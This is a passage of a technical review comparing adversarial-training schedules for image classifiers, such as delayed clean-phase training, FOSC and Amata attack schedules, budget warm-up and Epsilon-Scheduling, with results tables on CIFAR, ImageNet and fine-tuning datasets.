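Gupta, Dube and Verma argued in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) for starting training on clean images. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer image network with extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. They then used the network's weights from earlier epochs to generate adversarial test images, and tested the finished network on them.

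The finished network classified images attacked using its weights from early in training almost as accurately as clean ones. Attacks based on later weights fooled it more often. These attacks became much stronger after epoch 100, when the learning rate first fell, because the weights changed little from then on. Gupta and colleagues concluded that early adversarial examples have little influence on the finished network and may even lower its accuracy.

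That conclusion doesn't follow from this experiment, which measures only how well an attack transfers from one set of weights to another. Attacks often transfer poorly between networks that rely on different features. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues found that images attacked using an independently trained standard network lowered the accuracy of one of their robust networks only from 87.9% to 86.7%, while images attacked using an independently trained robust network lowered it to 69.4%. An early adversarial example might also be harmless to the finished network because training on such examples removed the weakness they exploited. To find out whether the early examples matter, researchers have to train a network without them.

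### Delayed adversarial training

In Gupta and colleagues' method, delayed adversarial training, the network trains on clean images until a switch epoch and on PGD images after it. Their rule of thumb is to switch once clean test accuracy has levelled off, but before the first cut in the learning rate.

They also give an automatic rule. Let A be the average training loss over the previous W epochs. The switch happens after the first epoch whose loss L satisfies

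$$|L-A|\le\frac{D}{100}\,A$$

Suppose W is 3 and D is 10. If the last three losses were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, their average is 0.41. A new loss of 0.30 is 27% below that average, so clean training continues. If the last three were 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, a new loss of 0.26 is only 8% below the average, so the attacks begin. Gupta and colleagues chose W and D by experiment.

The table compares regular and delayed training at the end of the full 155 epochs, with the regular run first in each cell.

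| Network and dataset | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 / 7.8 | 86.8% / 87.9% | 48.5% / 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 / 3.7 | 75.2% / 74.4% | 41.0% / 41.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 73.8% / 72.8% | 37.0% / 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 / 4.0 | 44.2% / 46.6% | 15.2% / 15.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 44.7% / 46.7% | 14.2% / 14.2% |

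The delayed runs were at least as robust in every case and took 36% to 47% less time. Judging by its training times, the WideResNet spent about 85 epochs on clean examples, more than half of the run.

Part of the gain in robustness arises because a delayed run has fewer adversarial epochs, and so less time for robust overfitting. When Gupta and colleagues limited overfitting by stopping both kinds of run soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the delayed ResNet-18's advantage shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5, and the regular ResNet-50 beat the delayed one by 0.7 points. Only the WideResNet still gained clearly from the delay, with 53.6% against 49.2%. Its lead was 3.8 points under a 100-step PGD attack, but nobody tested these networks with AutoAttack. Delaying the attacks seems to do little harm, but it does not dependably improve robustness.

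### How late the switch can come

Li and colleagues tried a range of switch epochs and did use AutoAttack. Their variant of adversarial training avoids robust overfitting, so overfitting did not put the regular run at a disadvantage. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

| Switch epoch | Training time (seconds) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
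| none | 18,000 | 50.50% |
| 90 | 12,150 | 49.44% |
| 100 | 11,500 | 49.02% |
| 110 | 10,850 | 49.11% |
| 140 | 8,900 | 47.20% |
| 150 | 8,250 | 43.60% |
| 160 | 7,600 | 43.22% |

Moving the switch from epoch 110 to epoch 140 removed 30 adversarial epochs and lost 1.9 points. Moving it from 140 to 150 removed only ten more and lost another 3.6 points. The amount of adversarial training is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop, but the learning rate could. A network that switches at epoch 140 trains on adversarial examples for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while one that switches at epoch 150 does so only at 0.001 or below.

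Gupta and colleagues also found that switching after the learning rate had fallen reduced both clean and robust accuracy. They concluded that a fully trained standard network is not a usable starting point. Li and colleagues, however, got good results when they switched after the first learning-rate cut, and recommend switching between epochs 110 and 140. The two findings are compatible because the WideResNet's learning rate fell at epochs 100 and 105, so nearly all of its late switches would also have come at a learning rate of 0.001 or less.

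Resetting the learning rate almost closed the gap in Pawlak's experiments with blurred images, and it might work here too. If so, even a fully trained standard network should be able to become robust.

### Fine-tuning a finished standard network

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, provide evidence that adversarial examples can wait until later in training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, by which time the learning rate had fallen from 0.1 to 0.0008. They then trained it on adversarial images for ten epochs, with a new optimiser and a new learning-rate schedule, in which the rate starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. They intend the slow start to preserve what the network learned from clean images, and the fast decay to leave little time for robust overfitting.

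On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for a slightly deeper WideResNet given regular adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning gave 23.29% robust accuracy, compared with 20.50% for regular adversarial training of the same architecture. Fine-tuning did slightly worse on ImageNet, where the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had 43.0% robust accuracy with a budget of 2/255, compared with 45.0% for regular adversarial training.

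More data in the clean phase helped. When Jeddi and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that had also been trained on a billion-scale image collection, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose to 50.5%, even though they fine-tuned it only on the ordinary training set.

They report that fine-tuning cuts adversarial training time on CIFAR-10 about tenfold, from 5,418 minutes to 486. The 486 minutes can't include the clean phase, because they list about 750 minutes for clean training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images. Adding that phase brings the total to roughly 1,240 minutes, which is a little over four times faster than regular adversarial training. The tenfold figure is right for someone who already has a trained standard network.

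It is less clear why robustness was higher on CIFAR-10. The two kinds of run differ in optimiser, learning-rate schedule and architecture as well as in how they start. In another experiment, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned the same standard network with several schedules, and the networks were more robust when the learning rate fell sooner. A fast-falling learning rate might therefore help a regular adversarial run just as much. The test attack was also weak. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, point out that it was a single run of PGD-20.

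### Adversarial Evolution Training

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a much shorter clean phase. Their method, Adversarial Evolution Training, consists of 20 clean epochs followed by 80 adversarial ones. They compare it with 100 adversarial epochs, using PGD-20 at 8/255 in both cases. Both runs use the same cosine learning-rate schedule, which decays to zero.

After the switch to adversarial examples, robust accuracy rises steeply within about five epochs, or ten in a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the features the network has already learned, which adversarial training only has to refine. A network with random weights has to learn useful features and make them robust at the same time.

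The next table gives accuracy with regular training first and Adversarial Evolution Training second. The Carlini–Wagner attack balances perturbation size against attack success instead of using a fixed perturbation budget.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.63% / 71.33% | 44.07% / 45.85% | 99.47% / 99.49% |
| FGSM | 45.85% / 46.11% | 22.58% / 23.08% | 96.97% / 98.64% |
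| PGD-20 | 41.12% / 41.79% | 19.77% / 19.32% | 96.85% / 96.94% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.26% / 44.90% | 14.77% / 16.31% | 95.05% / 95.38% |
| AutoAttack | 36.25% / 36.70% | 16.63% / 16.23% | 48.74% / 46.49% |

The CIFAR tests use a budget of 8/255 for FGSM, PGD-20 and AutoAttack. The MNIST tests use 16/255 for FGSM, 32/255 for PGD-20 and 64/255 for AutoAttack, and this larger budget partly explains the low AutoAttack figures on MNIST.

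The clean phase raised clean accuracy by almost two points on both CIFAR datasets. Its effect on robustness is uncertain. Under AutoAttack, it helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but hurt on the other two datasets. The paper reports the CIFAR-10 comparison twice more, with AutoAttack differences of −0.02 and +0.87 points. Wang and colleagues found larger gains, between 0.6 and 2.3 points, when they added a clean phase to three modified forms of adversarial training.

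All these networks are also far less robust than is normal for CIFAR-10. The regular run reached about 36% under AutoAttack, while the ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues reached 50.50% with the same budget. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used ResNets designed for larger photographs and replaced only the final layer, so the networks shrink a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first residual block. A clean phase that helps such a network might not help one better suited to small images.

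Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the clean phase:

| Clean epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.50% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.80% |
| 60 | 62.10% | 35.06% |

An adversarial epoch took 123.85 seconds and a clean one 19.25, so 10 to 30 clean epochs save 8% to 25% of the training time. Longer clean phases save more but reduce robustness. Gupta and colleagues made more than half of their epochs clean without this loss, perhaps because their learning rate was still at its maximum when the attacks began. With the cosine schedule, the learning rate has already halved by epoch 50. But the run with 50 clean epochs also has only 50 adversarial ones, so its lower robustness could come from the lower learning rate, less adversarial training, or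 both.

### The generalisation bound

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on a bound on the final network's expected loss on new attacked images:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h_T)\le\bar R+\frac{L\,M}{T}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

In round t of T, the network h_t trains on images from a distribution D_t, and its average training loss is R̂_t(h_t). The first term, R̄, is the average of these losses over all rounds. The constant L limits how quickly the loss changes as the image changes. M is the sum of the Wasserstein distances between successive distributions, each of which is the average distance that the images of one distribution have to move to turn it into the next. The last term shrinks as the number of training images, n, grows, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

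According to Wang and colleagues, a clean phase reduces the effect of the second term, because the features it builds make later changes in the training images matter less. The argument has a problem before it reaches this point. To derive the bound, they assume that the expected loss in the final round is no higher than the average over all rounds:

$$R_T(h_T)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t(h_t)$$

The bound assumes that the final loss is no higher than the average loss over all rounds. This is true if the loss falls from each round to the next, but the loss jumps when training switches from clean to adversarial images. If the loss is 0.5 in each of 20 clean rounds and 1.5 in each of 80 adversarial rounds, the average is 1.3, which is less than the final loss of 1.5. The assumption can therefore fail for the method the bound is meant to support.

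The bound also doesn't match the experiments. Clean rounds have a low loss, and the distribution of images doesn't change between them, so replacing adversarial rounds with clean ones tends to lower the bound's first two terms. The bound would therefore be near its minimum if the attacks began just before training ended. In the experiments, however, robust accuracy fell when the clean phase lasted longer than 30 epochs.

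Wang and colleagues also assume that clean training brings the features of clean and attacked images closer together, but they do not measure the distance. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* found these features far apart in networks that had finished standard training, which suggests the opposite. The case for Adversarial Evolution Training therefore rests on its accuracy results.

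### Starting from a robust network instead

Croce and Hein found that starting from a standard network was a large disadvantage. They wanted a network that resists three kinds of attack at once. ℓ∞ attacks limit the change to each pixel value, ℓ₂ attacks limit the total length of the perturbation, and ℓ₁ attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

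They fine-tuned two ResNet-18 networks, one with standard training and one with full adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. Each fine-tuning batch used either an ℓ₁ or an ℓ∞ attack, and whichever was succeeding more often was more likely to be chosen. They left out ℓ₂ attacks because, for a linear classifier, resisting the other two at their chosen budgets guarantees resistance to ℓ₂ attacks.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Standard start: clean / robust to all three | ℓ∞-robust start: clean / robust to all three |
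|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% / 0.0% | 83.7% / 7.7% |
| 3 | 66.6% / 29.8% | 82.3% / 41.2% |
| 5 | 70.6% / 33.4% | 83.0% / 43.1% |
| 10 | 75.4% / 36.9% | 84.0% / 42.8% |
| 15 | 76.0% / 40.0% | 84.6% / 43.2% |

After three epochs, the network that started with standard training was 11.4 points behind in robustness. After 15 epochs, it was 3.2 points behind and still improving.

The robust network had already had about 80 epochs of adversarial training, so the two networks did not receive equal amounts of it. A better benchmark is a network that Croce and Hein trained from random weights on the same mixture of attacks for 80 epochs. It reached 42.4%, only 2.4 points more than the standard network reached in 15 epochs, although the 80-epoch network's clean accuracy was about six points higher. A few epochs are not enough to make a standard network fully robust to all three attacks, but the results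 don't show that standard training does permanent harm.

The starting point matters more when the task changes. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks with standard training on large image collections and fine-tuned them on new datasets with constant-strength attacks. With an attack budget of 4/255, a Swin vision transformer reached only 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy at classifying aircraft. It reached 73.8% and 32.0% when the budget started at zero and rose during training.

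With constant attacks, accuracy on the aircraft data stayed below 5% until after epoch 30, and longer delays before accuracy rose were associated with worse final accuracy. In delayed adversarial training, the network has already learned the classes when the attacks begin, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues' networks had to learn new classes while under attack. Those networks' failures therefore support training on clean examples from the task itself first, though switching to attacks abruptly might still do worse than switching gradually.

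Researchers disagree about whether the pretrained network needs to be robust. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) concludes that adversarially robust pretraining is needed for robustness on a new task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 1,440 combinations of network, dataset and fine-tuning method, and found that convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, despite the popularity of robust pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that robust pretraining speeds up fine-tuning and improves the result, but adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network contributes most.

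### How well the comparisons are matched

The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of a clean start:

| Study | Training attacks | Total epochs | Learning rate | Strongest test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR | same | same (155) | same | PGD-100 |
| Li and colleagues | same | same (200) | same | AutoAttack |
| Jeddi and colleagues | not fully stated | different | different | PGD-20 |
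| Wang and colleagues | same | same (100) | same | AutoAttack |
| Croce and Hein | same in fine-tuning | different | similar in fine-tuning | two PGD versions from AutoAttack |

In their MNIST runs, Gupta and colleagues restarted the optimiser and its learning rate at the switch, so those runs are less well matched than the CIFAR ones.

None of the studies gives both kinds of run the same number of adversarial epochs. Having fewer can lower robustness by leaving the network undertrained on adversarial examples, or raise it by limiting robust overfitting. Li and colleagues largely avoid the second effect, so their result is the best estimate. They find that a network loses about 1 to 1.5 points when 90 to 110 of its 200 epochs are clean. Some of that loss may come from less adversarial training rather than from its timing.

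### What equal robustness implies

If a delayed run ends up about as robust as a regular one, it did not need adversarial examples in its first epochs. But those epochs may still have been important, because the network spent them learning features from clean images. Loo and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 76.15% with frozen standard features, which also suggests that such features are useful for robustness, if that figure is reliable. Adversarial examples introduced later might then only have to remove the fragile parts of existing features, which some researchers call feature purification.

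*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) provides more direct evidence that the clean epochs contribute something. It compared full adversarial training from random weights with the same training from a network that had already completed standard training. Starting from the trained network improved both clean and robust accuracy across several architectures. However, that network had been through a complete standard training run, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first few epochs contribute.

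One could measure what the clean phase contributes to a delayed run by comparing a run of 85 clean and then 70 adversarial epochs with a network trained from random weights for only the same 70 adversarial epochs, at the same learning rates. If the second network were equally robust, the clean epochs would have been unnecessary too. If it were less robust, early training would matter even though early attacks do not. None of the studies in the table reports this comparison.

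## The view that strong adversarial examples at the start do harm

Researchers who start training on clean images mainly want to save computation. Others make the stronger claim that full-strength attacks in the first epochs leave the finished network less accurate, less robust, or both. If they are right, the first epochs matter because they can do lasting harm, even if a network could later learn everything it needs to be robust.

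Researchers have tried two ways of weakening the early attacks. One is to shrink the perturbation budget, so that even the worst permitted perturbation does little damage. The other is to keep the full budget but use an attack that often fails to find the worst perturbation within it, such as a single FGSM step.

### Measuring how well an attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how thoroughly an attack has used its budget. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an original image x⁰ and its attacked version xᵏ, it is

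$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x-x^k,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

This is a linear estimate of how much further the loss could rise if the attacker moved from xᵏ to the best point within the budget. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if the attack has already pushed every pixel to the edge of the budget in the direction that raises the loss. A lower value means the attack has converged better.

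For an image with two pixels, a budget of 1 and a gradient of (3, −1), the perturbation (1, −1) gives 4 − 4 = 0, so the attack has converged. The perturbation (1, 0.5) gives 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, because the second pixel is still 1.5 away from its worst value and the loss has a slope of 1 in that direction.

To check the measure, the team trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255, attacked the test images, and sorted them into 20 groups by FOSC. The network's accuracy fell roughly linearly as FOSC decreased.

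They then trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks used step sizes of ε/2 or ε/4, and their training examples in the last epoch had FOSC values closer to zero than those of the other networks. The loss on these examples was almost the same for every step size, so it would not have revealed this difference. This is the main evidence that well-converged attacks help late in training, but it is only a correlation, because they used each step size throughout training and not just in the last epochs.

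### Weaker attacks in the first 20 epochs

Wang, Ma and colleagues also compared FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run. It was much lower at epoch 10, so PGD found well-converged examples more easily then than later in training. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong examples early on.

They tested the idea by training with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. The finished network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. The later PGD attacks also converged better, with more than 35% of the examples in the lowest FOSC range (0 to 0.1), compared with less than 30% before.

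This experiment changes only the first epochs and measures robustness at the end, as a causal test should. However, it covers only one small network and one perturbation budget, and the low FOSC at epoch 10 has other possible explanations. FOSC cannot exceed 2ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so it is low for any attack when the loss barely depends on the image. Networks with random weights are also nearly linear within a small perturbation budget, so attacks on them converge easily.

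Because of this near-linearity, any benefit from switching to FGSM would have to arise later in the 20 epochs, once extra attack steps make a difference. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that very hard examples inhibit feature learning or make the network learn overly complex features too soon, but they did not measure the features.

### Strengthening the attack gradually

Their training method replaces the sudden change of attack with a schedule. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC has fallen to

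$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10 they set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100. The threshold is therefore 0.4 at epoch 20, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. They compared this schedule with constant PGD-10 and with curriculum adversarial training, a 2018 method by Cai, Liu and Song that raises the number of PGD steps during training.

| Network | Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
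|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | constant | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8-layer | rising number of steps | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8-layer | FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet | constant | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | rising number of steps | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet | FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The FOSC schedule raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points under PGD-20 but by less than one point under the Carlini–Wagner attack. It raised the small network's clean accuracy by about six points and lowered the WideResNet's by about two.

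The paper also proves that training with this schedule converges. If every training example has a FOSC of at most δ, the squared gradient of the adversarial loss, averaged over T updates, is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient between batches, Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and the other constants describe how smooth and how curved the loss is. Only the last term depends on the attack, and it grows with δ. The proof therefore shows that training can tolerate imperfect attacks, but it gives no reason to prefer them at the start.

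Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) reported a less favourable independent test in *Amata*, training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method. Under PGD-20, the FOSC schedule reached 47.75% accuracy, compared with 47.31% for constant PGD-10. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it reached only 47.70%, compared with 51.73% for constant PGD-10. The FOSC schedule also took 13% longer.

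Their own method, Amata, raises the number of attack steps K and shrinks the step size α as training proceeds:

$$K_t=K_{\min}+(K_{\max}-K_{\min})\frac{t}{T},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

With τ = 20/255 and K rising from 2 to 10, the attack starts with two steps of 10/255 and ends with about ten steps of 2/255. The total distance stays the same, but the search becomes finer. The network reached 47.62% accuracy under PGD-20 and 52.94% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and training took 62% as long as with constant PGD-10. A network trained with two steps throughout reached only 31.70% under PGD-20, so a coarse attack is enough early in training but not for the whole run.

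Ye, Li and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. As training went on, the loss changed more steeply with the image, and by epoch 10 a two-step attack failed to find strong adversarial examples. In a model with one weight, which starts at θ₀, they derived the best schedule exactly:

$$K_t^*=\frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2e^{-2t}+1}$$

For θ₀ = 2, the number of steps rises fivefold over training. But the quantity this schedule minimises includes a penalty for every attack step, so the derivation shows where to use limited computation, not that extra early steps would do damage. The results on larger datasets also suggest that strong early attacks waste computation rather than do harm. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, Amata scored 28.3% under PGD-20 and constant attacks scored 28.5%. On ImageNet, where the team combined Amata with another fast method, the figures were 31.2% with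 Amata and 31.5% without.

### Budget warm-up

Budget warm-up weakens the early attacks by limiting their size. If the budget starts at zero and reaches its target after D epochs, the linear and cosine versions use these budgets in epoch d:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\frac{d}{D},\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{cos}}(d)=\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

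With a target of 8/255 and a ten-epoch warm-up, the linear version uses a budget of 1.6/255 at epoch 2, and the cosine version uses about 0.76/255. Both reach 4/255 at epoch 5. By epoch 8 the cosine version has the larger budget, 7.24/255 against 6.4/255.

Liu and colleagues recommended warm-up because large budgets keep a network near its starting weights for longer. In their CIFAR-10 runs, they set the budget to rise towards 16/255 but capped it at 8/255, which it reached halfway through the schedule. Warm-up therefore lasted about 100 epochs in a 200-epoch run without resets.

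They also tested a periodic version. It resets the learning rate and the budget at epochs 100 and 150, saves a network at the end of each period, and combines the predictions of the three networks. Combining networks usually improves accuracy by itself, so the benefit of warm-up is visible only when the two changes are separated. These are the results for ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under PGD-10 and under a 100-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

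| Budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | one | 81.38% | 45.00% | 42.74% |
| linear warm-up | one | 81.45% | 46.54% | 44.31% |
| constant | three combined | 79.00% | 51.02% | 49.71% |
| linear warm-up | three combined | 79.74% | 51.40% | 50.27% |

Warm-up alone added about 1.5 points of robust accuracy, well above the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less. The resets and the combination of three networks added six to seven points without warm-up, and adding warm-up to them gained only about half a point more. On VGG, linear warm-up raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% but hardly changed robust accuracy.

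The effect was clearer on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. Under Square Attack, the strongest attack in that comparison, robust accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.0% with linear warm-up and 83.2% with cosine warm-up. Warm-up also made training work over a wider range of learning rates, because it sped up runs with low rates and kept runs with high rates from diverging.

Gradually raising the learning rate did not work as well as gradually raising the budget when Liu and colleagues tried it on MNIST. They kept the budget constant at 0.4 and increased the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs. With a final learning rate of 0.0001, the networks were less robust than with budget warm-up. With 0.0003 or 0.001, results varied widely over five runs, and some runs failed to converge. A low learning rate addresses part of the problem by making the steps smaller, but the attack still cancels the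 same share of the useful gradient.

### ResNets and vision transformers trained from scratch

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, however, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found almost no benefit from warm-up for ordinary ResNets. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255. Without warm-up, the network reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. Increasing the perturbation budget linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs gave 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%. Clean accuracy rose by no more than 0.3 points, and learning-rate warm-up made just as little difference.

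Pang and colleagues used a much shorter warm-up than Liu and colleagues. They also tested the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, while Liu and colleagues tested the last one, which robust overfitting affects more. Either difference could explain why one team found a gain of 1.5 points and the other found none. Small gains are also hard to interpret because other settings matter more. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

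They also tested a method that stops each attack soon after it succeeds and allows extra steps from certain epochs on. The method raised clean accuracy by three to four points and hardly changed accuracy under PGD-10, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points or more. Its attacks also stay weaker late in training, so the drop under AutoAttack isn't evidence against weak attacks at the start.

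Vision transformers seem to benefit more. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) combined budget warm-up with larger weight decay and much lighter data augmentation, meaning fewer random alterations of the training images. On ImageNet, this raised robust accuracy by 13.1 points over the usual transformer recipe. Warm-up doesn't account for the whole gain, since dropping the heavy augmentation added 3.84 points by itself in smaller experiments. The team also found that attacks with few steps were more effective throughout training with the new recipe, and they link the higher robustness to these stronger attacks, so weak attacks don't fully explain the recipe's success.

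*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) weakens the early attacks differently, by randomly blocking gradients in the attention layers and masking parts of the perturbation. On four types of transformer, every warm-up length from 5 to 25 epochs improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, and the exact length made little difference. The gain from the warm-up itself can be modest for transformers too. In one comparison, a small transformer gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack and 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

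### Fine-tuning networks that are not robust

The largest effects come from the fine-tuning experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, who trained networks on five image datasets for 50 epochs. Without attacks, the networks began to learn the new classes in the first epoch. Constant attacks at 4/255 delayed learning by more than 30 epochs on the aircraft dataset. The delay was shorter on easier datasets, with validation accuracy passing 5% around epoch 25 on the car dataset and around epoch 10 on Caltech256.

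The correlation between this delay and the loss of final accuracy was above 0.9. Larger budgets increase both, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave that question open. Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, multiplies the target budget by

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

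They used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for 12 epochs. The attack budget then rises, reaching 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and staying at 4/255 for the last 13 epochs. The table shows some results at 4/255, listing constant attacks before the schedule.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7% / 73.8% | 4.8% / 32.0% |
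| ResNet-50, aircraft | 8.4% / 53.1% | 2.9% / 11.1% |
| ResNet-50, cars | 4.2% / 70.0% | 2.9% / 19.3% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 80.0% / 85.4% | 57.2% / 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.5% / 76.6% | 40.0% / 34.7% |
| Swin, dog breeds | 61.9% / 72.7% | 26.9% / 24.3% |

These robust accuracies come from a ten-step version of PGD with an adaptive step size. Full AutoAttack gave similar results where the team tried it, with 31.4% instead of 32.0% for the scheduled Swin on aircraft. The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the constant attacks and reused those values with the schedule, so tuning did not favour their method.

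Clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. Robust accuracy at the target budget fell in nine of them, including four of the six networks on dog breeds. In most of these nine, training with constant-strength attacks already worked fairly well. The schedule loses some robustness there partly because it includes fewer epochs at full strength.

Ngnawé and colleagues also report expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. It rose in every case, including Swin on dog breeds, where it went from 44.2% to 48.5% even though accuracy at the full budget fell. Expected robustness is a reasonable measure if attacks will vary in strength, but not if a model has to withstand the strongest permitted attack.

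To test whether the order of the budgets matters or only their average, they trained networks with a budget drawn at random for each epoch, between zero and the target. The average is half the target, as it is under their schedule. On aircraft, Swin reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy with random budgets, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule, so the order matters a great deal. The runs also differ at the end, but the scheduled run finishes with 13 epochs at full strength, which should lower its clean accuracy if anything. The gap in clean accuracy therefore suggests that the strong attacks early in the random runs caused the harm.

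Networks that are already robust don't need the schedule. When Ngnawé and colleagues started from adversarially pretrained networks, constant attacks worked well, and the schedule usually lowered robustness. A robust ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 62.0% robust accuracy on aircraft with constant attacks and 49.7% with the schedule. The non-robust version reached at most 38.0%.

### When warm-up matters

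Warm-up tends to help more at larger budgets. The gain from the FOSC schedule shrank as Wang, Ma and colleagues lowered the budget to 2/255, where even a simple attack converges easily. Ngnawé and colleagues cite an earlier method that raises the budget linearly, which showed gains only at 24/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. But there is no fixed threshold for a large budget, since 4/255 was enough to ruin fine-tuning on aircraft.

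Warm-up helps small networks more than large ones. Liu and colleagues' narrow MNIST networks could not train without it, while ResNet-18 gained only about 1.5 points from it.

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) studies a hard task, in which each training label names only one class that the image does not belong to. When the researchers combined adversarial training with each of seven existing methods for such labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the PGD-20 attack was between 10.5% and 13.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They also measured gradients for one of these methods on Kuzushiji, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. Early in training, gradients from different images pointed in very different directions, and almost no gradient reached the first layer.

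Their solution combines cosine budget warm-up with attacks based on the network's own guesses at the true labels. It reached 43.3% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.4% for training with ordinary labels. Warm-up alone worked well for a small network on Kuzushiji but added little for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain there came from the guessed labels, because starting with weak attacks couldn't make up for how little information the given labels contained.

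In fine-tuning, the benefit of Epsilon-Scheduling also depends on how difficult the task is. On Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, it raised Swin's robust accuracy at 4/255 only from 85.1% to 85.5%. ResNet-50 also gained a great deal on cars and aircraft, so the type of network matters less than the contrast between ResNets and transformers trained from scratch suggests.

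### Whether the harm is specific to the first epochs

If strong attacks did harm only at the start, delaying them would prevent it. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Swin on cars with a full budget of 4/255 and different values of T₁ and T₂. Some runs went straight from clean images to the full budget, and others increased the budget gradually.

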